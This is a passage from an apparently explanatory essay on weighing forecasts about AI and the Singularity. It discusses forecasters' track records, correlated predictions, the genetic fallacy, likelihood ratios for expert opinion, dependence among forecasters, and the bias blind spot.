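These totals make the evidence look larger than it is. A reader of Armstrong's results noted that a forecaster can present the growth of computing power as one prediction, or as separate predictions about things such as laptops and supercomputers, which will mostly succeed or fail together. If the results of any two of a person's predictions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* predictions provide as much information about that person's success rate as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If the correlation were only 0.2, Kurzweil's 105 predictions for 2019 would be equivalent to about five independent ones (105 ÷ 21.8).

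Enthusiasts and sceptics about AI have each been right in roughly one large test. All 15 of the early dates in Armstrong and Sotala's collection failed for the same reason, that human-level AI had not arrived, so everyone who had said "not yet" was right. Since 2022, the people who expected fast progress have mostly been closer to the truth, mainly because language models improved rapidly. Enthusiasts about technology in general have no such record, given how forecasts of carbon capture, virtual reality and life expectancy turned out.

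A sceptic can also build a good record too easily. Luu rates the economist Bryan Caplan's record as 100 per cent accurate, because Caplan makes very cautious predictions and bets against other people's rash ones. If one in twenty predictions of a transformation comes true, someone who rejects them all will be right 95 per cent of the time but will have given no warning of the transformation that happens.

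More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Reaching 2030 without AGI would therefore do little to show that the superforecasters understood AI better, and it might take many more years without AGI to make the difference clear.

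Some forecasters are making their predictions easier to check. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) he began marking them himself, which he planned to do every year. Kurzweil also marked his own predictions and gave himself 102 out of 108, so it would be better if somebody else marked Brooks's.

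## How much to discount a forecast because of who makes it

Nobody can check a forecast about 2045 yet, so people often judge the forecaster instead. They point out that Kurzweil hopes to live for ever, that staff at AI companies may own shares, or that a sceptic has barely used the latest models. These can be good reasons to give a forecast less weight, but they almost never show that it is wrong.

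### When the cause of a belief matters

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses the example of objecting to smoking bans because the Nazis had them. Smoking would be just as harmful if the Nazi party had never existed. "People expect the Singularity because they fear death, so it won't happen" is a bad argument for the same reason, since their fear doesn't affect what machines will be able to do.

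A *debunking argument* has a more modest conclusion. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes two steps: a person would hold a certain belief whether or not it was true, and anyone who learns this about their own belief should abandon it. Suppose you think sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learn that you have caught a virus that makes people think so. You no longer have a reason for the belief, but you haven't learned that sunlight is safe.

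Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why we can't conclude that a belief is false just because it comes from wishful thinking. Wishful thinking, like a toy fortune-telling ball, gives answers that have nothing to do with the truth, so they are sometimes right by luck. To infer that a belief is false, we would need to know that its cause tends to produce false beliefs in particular, as when a teenager is determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. Klement thinks such cases are rare.

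Naming the cause of a belief isn't always a criticism. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because of a memory. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. "You only expect so much from AI because you use it every day" may also name a good reason, since daily use is one way to learn what AI can do.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses an imagined experiment to examine when the cause of a belief should make someone less confident in it. People watch a short video and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill patients. Afterwards the experimenters reveal that half the videos contained hidden messages that pushed viewers towards one reading of the data. A participant who found the data convincing has to judge how likely a mistake is without relying on the belief that pets help,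 because that belief is in doubt. They can't sensibly reason that pets do help and so the video didn't affect them. They can use the fact that they had a 50 per cent chance of seeing the hidden messages.

Vavova distinguishes evidence that someone is mistaken from the mere possibility of error, which everyone always faces. By that standard, telling a believer in the Singularity "You have watched too many films" raises only the possibility of error unless films make people think such technology is more likely. Experiments so far haven't settled whether they do. Someone who accuses sceptics of doubting out of habit needs the same kind of evidence.

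The real case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen is harder. He chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, and later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a disputed distinction about meaning, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. White thinks Cohen should be troubled only by the fact that other intelligent people disagree with him. Vavova replies that a belief can be suspect even when nobody disagrees, for example if a dictator has brainwashed everyone. She thinks Cohen has good reason to worry because he considered the two universities equally good, yet at least one must be leading its students to the wrong view.

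An engineer who joins an AI company and comes to share its expectations may have seen evidence at work that outsiders lack. The engineer's position may therefore differ from that of Cohen, who didn't think Oxford had given him any special insight.

### What a yes or a no is worth

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) treats an expert's opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio, like the news about AI in the earlier example of two readers. The ratio is how often the forecaster would say the technology is coming if it is, divided by how often they would say so if it isn't. A pure debunking argument claims that these two rates are equal, which makes the ratio 1.

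Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology will arrive by a given date, and then hears one forecaster's opinion. The rates below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for people who make predictions about the Singularity.

| Forecaster | Says yes if it will arrive | Says yes if it won't | Listener's credence after a yes | Listener's credence after a no |
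|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 70% | 20% | 47% | 9% |
| Enthusiast | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 5% | 50% | 17% |
| Ignores the evidence | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

The informed forecaster's yes has a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 20, or 3.5, so it raises the listener's odds from 20:80 to 70:80, a credence of about 47 per cent. The enthusiast's yes has a ratio of only 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, and raises the listener's credence by about 3 points. But the enthusiast would say no 5 per cent of the time if the technology is coming and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't, so a no divides the listener's odds by four and lowers the credence to about 6 per cent.

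The sceptic is the opposite of the enthusiast. The listener expects a no from the sceptic, so hearing one hardly matters. A yes multiplies the odds by four and raises the listener's estimate to 50 per cent, slightly higher than a yes from the informed forecaster would, even though the sceptic would say no to four out of five technologies that do arrive.

An enthusiast's forecast can still be informative, mostly when it differs from what enthusiasts usually predict. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates later at the end of 2025, outsiders had more reason to take notice than if the group had repeated its early dates. Similarly, a roboticist known for doubting grand predictions would provide strong evidence by announcing that human-level AI was five years away.

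A sceptic's surprising agreement with a forecast matters, however, only if it would take good evidence to make the sceptic agree. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, describes a student who copies a classmate's exam answer unless a die lands on six, in which case he writes the opposite. His disagreement with the classmate is unexpected, but it shows only how the die landed. A sceptic's agreement is no more informative if it is given for publicity or out of boredom with saying no.

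Goldman also describes a 1999 study in which researchers did count conclusions, using published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit funding, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A reader should therefore expect a company-funded report to be favourable almost whatever the drug is like. But companies may also choose to fund research on drugs that already look promising, so the gap may not measure bias alone. The same difficulty arises with optimism among staff at AI companies.

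### Back to the prior, not to disbelief

Suppose the listener hears a yes, assumes the forecaster is informed, and moves from 20 to 47 per cent. The listener then learns that this forecaster says yes 90 per cent of the time regardless of the evidence. The listener should return to 20 per cent. Dropping to 5 per cent because "only cranks believe this" would be the genetic fallacy again.

A yes can lower the listener's credence below 20 per cent only if the forecaster is more likely to say yes when the technology isn't coming than when it is. If the forecaster says yes 40 per cent of the time when it is coming and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, a yes reduces the listener's credence to about 14 per cent. This could happen if, for instance, a company made its boldest promises when its research was going badly, but that claim about the company would need its own evidence.

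Enthusiasts have poor records, but a poor record alone doesn't make an enthusiast's next prediction evidence against the technology. Suppose only one in five such technologies arrives on time. Someone who says yes to all of them will be wrong 80 per cent of the time, which looks worse than Klement's fortune-telling ball, which gets half of its yes-or-no questions right. These failures show only that most of the technologies were unlikely. This person's next yes still has a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would say yes whether or not the technology was going to arrive on time.

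The 20 per cent prior must also come from a source other than enthusiasts' forecasts. A listener who based it on years of such forecasts has already counted them and should discount them too.

### Many voices, one source

If two informed forecasters independently say yes, the listener's probability should rise from 20 per cent to about 75, because each forecast multiplies the odds by 3.5. If one of them only repeats the other, it should stay at the 47 per cent reached after one forecast. Goldman compares this to a guru with blind followers. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, since they believe all the same things, but counting them adds no evidence.

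A second forecaster's agreement supports a prediction only if they are more likely to agree when the first forecaster is right than when the first is wrong. If they adopt the first forecaster's view 80 per cent of the time whether or not it is right, their agreement adds no evidence, even though they sometimes disagree.

Barnett gives the example of a student who copies an answer but checks it, with a 50 per cent chance of catching a mistake. If the second forecaster checks the first one's yes in the same way, they will always agree when it is correct and agree half the time when it is mistaken. The second yes then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which brings the listener to 64 per cent, between the results for a copy and for an independent opinion. Many of the forecasters who revised their views in November 2026 were reacting to one METR report, but those who looked for errors in it before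 accepting it provided some evidence beyond the report itself.

Forecasters who have never heard of each other can also be dependent, if they use the same method. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from its strut, and one person who judges it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say a chicken is male and the one person says it is female, it is equally likely to be either, because the disagreement is between two methods. Similarly, a thousand people who extend the same graph of computing power to the same date should count for little more than one.

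Independence matters most when the evidence is weak. If enthusiasts with the rates in the table were independent, seven or eight of them would together provide about as much evidence as one informed forecaster, and ten would raise the listener's probability from 20 to 58 per cent. But enthusiasts who read the same books and work with the same people may all say yes for the same reason, and then even a thousand of them might leave the listener near 23 per cent.

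Some philosophers dispute that copied opinions count for nothing. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey points out that people often choose carefully whom to rely on. If a careful person decides to trust a forecaster, that is some evidence that the forecaster is trustworthy. Barnett accepts this but thinks it fits his own test, which counts agreement as evidence unless we could have predicted it with certainty. If the careful person might have decided against the forecaster, we couldn't have been certain they would agree, so their agreement counts for something.

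A listener seldom knows enough to work out the exact discount. Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives an example in which one piece of evidence alone would make you 90 per cent confident of a claim, and another alone would make you 9 per cent confident. These two figures don't determine how confident you should be after learning both, because that also depends on how the two pieces of evidence are related.

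### Seeing bias mainly in opponents

Discounting a forecast because of who makes it gives people a respectable way to ignore anyone they disagree with. In *The bias blind spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had just shown the common bias of rating themselves better than average read about this bias and still insisted that their ratings had been accurate and objective. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) notes that children also tend to think they are less biased than others.

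Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, traces the bias blind spot to two main sources besides the general wish to think well of oneself. People look for bias in themselves by introspection, although bias mostly works unconsciously. They also assume they see the world as it is, and conclude that anyone who sees it differently must be biased. In one experiment that Ballantyne (2015) describes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, students thought the American president was more biased by self-interest if they opposed his decision to invade Iraq than if they supported it.

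Discounting forecasters for bias could have a large effect on what people predict. Suppose two listeners both start at 20 per cent and hear two informed, independent forecasters, one who says yes and one who says no. A listener who counts both should end up at about 25 per cent. If one listener dismisses the no as prejudice, they will end up at 47 per cent. If the other dismisses the yes as wishful thinking, they will end up at 9 per cent, and each will feel that they have only corrected for bias.

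Ballantyne also argues that people look for things that might distort an opponent's judgement but not for things that might improve it. He considers a father who thinks his son won a music contest. We would normally discount his opinion, but perhaps less if he turned out to be a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Similarly, a critic of an AI company's forecast will notice the employees' shares more readily than their experience with unreleased models. An enthusiast may notice that a sceptical professor rarely uses AI but overlook the professor's decades of watching similar predictions fail.

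Trying harder to be fair may not help much. Ballantyne compares the problem to flying a small aircraft at high altitude, where a shortage of oxygen can ruin a pilot's reasoning while it still feels normal. The pilot can't discover the problem by thinking carefully and needs an oxygen detector. People are often advised to argue against their own first judgement, but those who try too hard to do this can end up more convinced that they were right.

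Ballantyne concludes that people should often be less confident in their controversial views, because they can't dismiss as many opponents as they would like. He also wants more impersonal ways of judging bias, but isn't sure what they would be. One possibility is to decide how much weight a forecaster deserves before finding out what they predict. A listener could write down the two rates for "a senior researcher at an AI company" or "an economist who studies automation" and then apply them whatever the forecast turns out to be. The listener might still choose unfair rates for a whole profession, but couldn't change them to suit the forecast.

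### Judging the argument and the record instead

If you can assess a forecaster's reasons, you have less need to assess the forecaster. When an expert believes something only because of an argument, and you understand the argument as well as the expert does, the expert's agreement adds little because it rests on evidence you have already counted. A comment on *Argument Screens Off Authority* recommends relying on arguments over authority wherever possible, because people tend to trust authority too much even when they can partly check the reasoning. It makes an exception for global warming, where there are so many observations that a lay person will do better trying to decide whom to trust than trying to check them all.

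Anyone can check Good's argument for an intelligence explosion for weak steps, and his hopes and fears are irrelevant to whether it holds. But outsiders can't do the same for a claim about how much AI is speeding up a company's research when the company has withheld much of the evidence, so they have to rely partly on who is making the claim. Readers who judge an argument directly can also miss their own bias, since disliking a conclusion may make the argument for it seem weaker than it is.

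Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for people without expertise. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can tell that the astronomer knows something. Predictions of the Singularity can't yet be checked this way, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to people's long-range views.

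To judge how much a forecaster's record should count, a listener also needs to know how often comparable technologies arrive on time. Suppose 40 per cent of a futurist's predictions came true. If only 20 per cent of comparable technologies arrived on time, the futurist's prediction raised the odds from 20:80 to 40:60, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If 40 per cent of them did, the ratio is 1, and the prediction didn't change the odds. Kurzweil's scores don't come with a rate for comparable technologies, so a listener can't use them to work out how much his next prediction should count.
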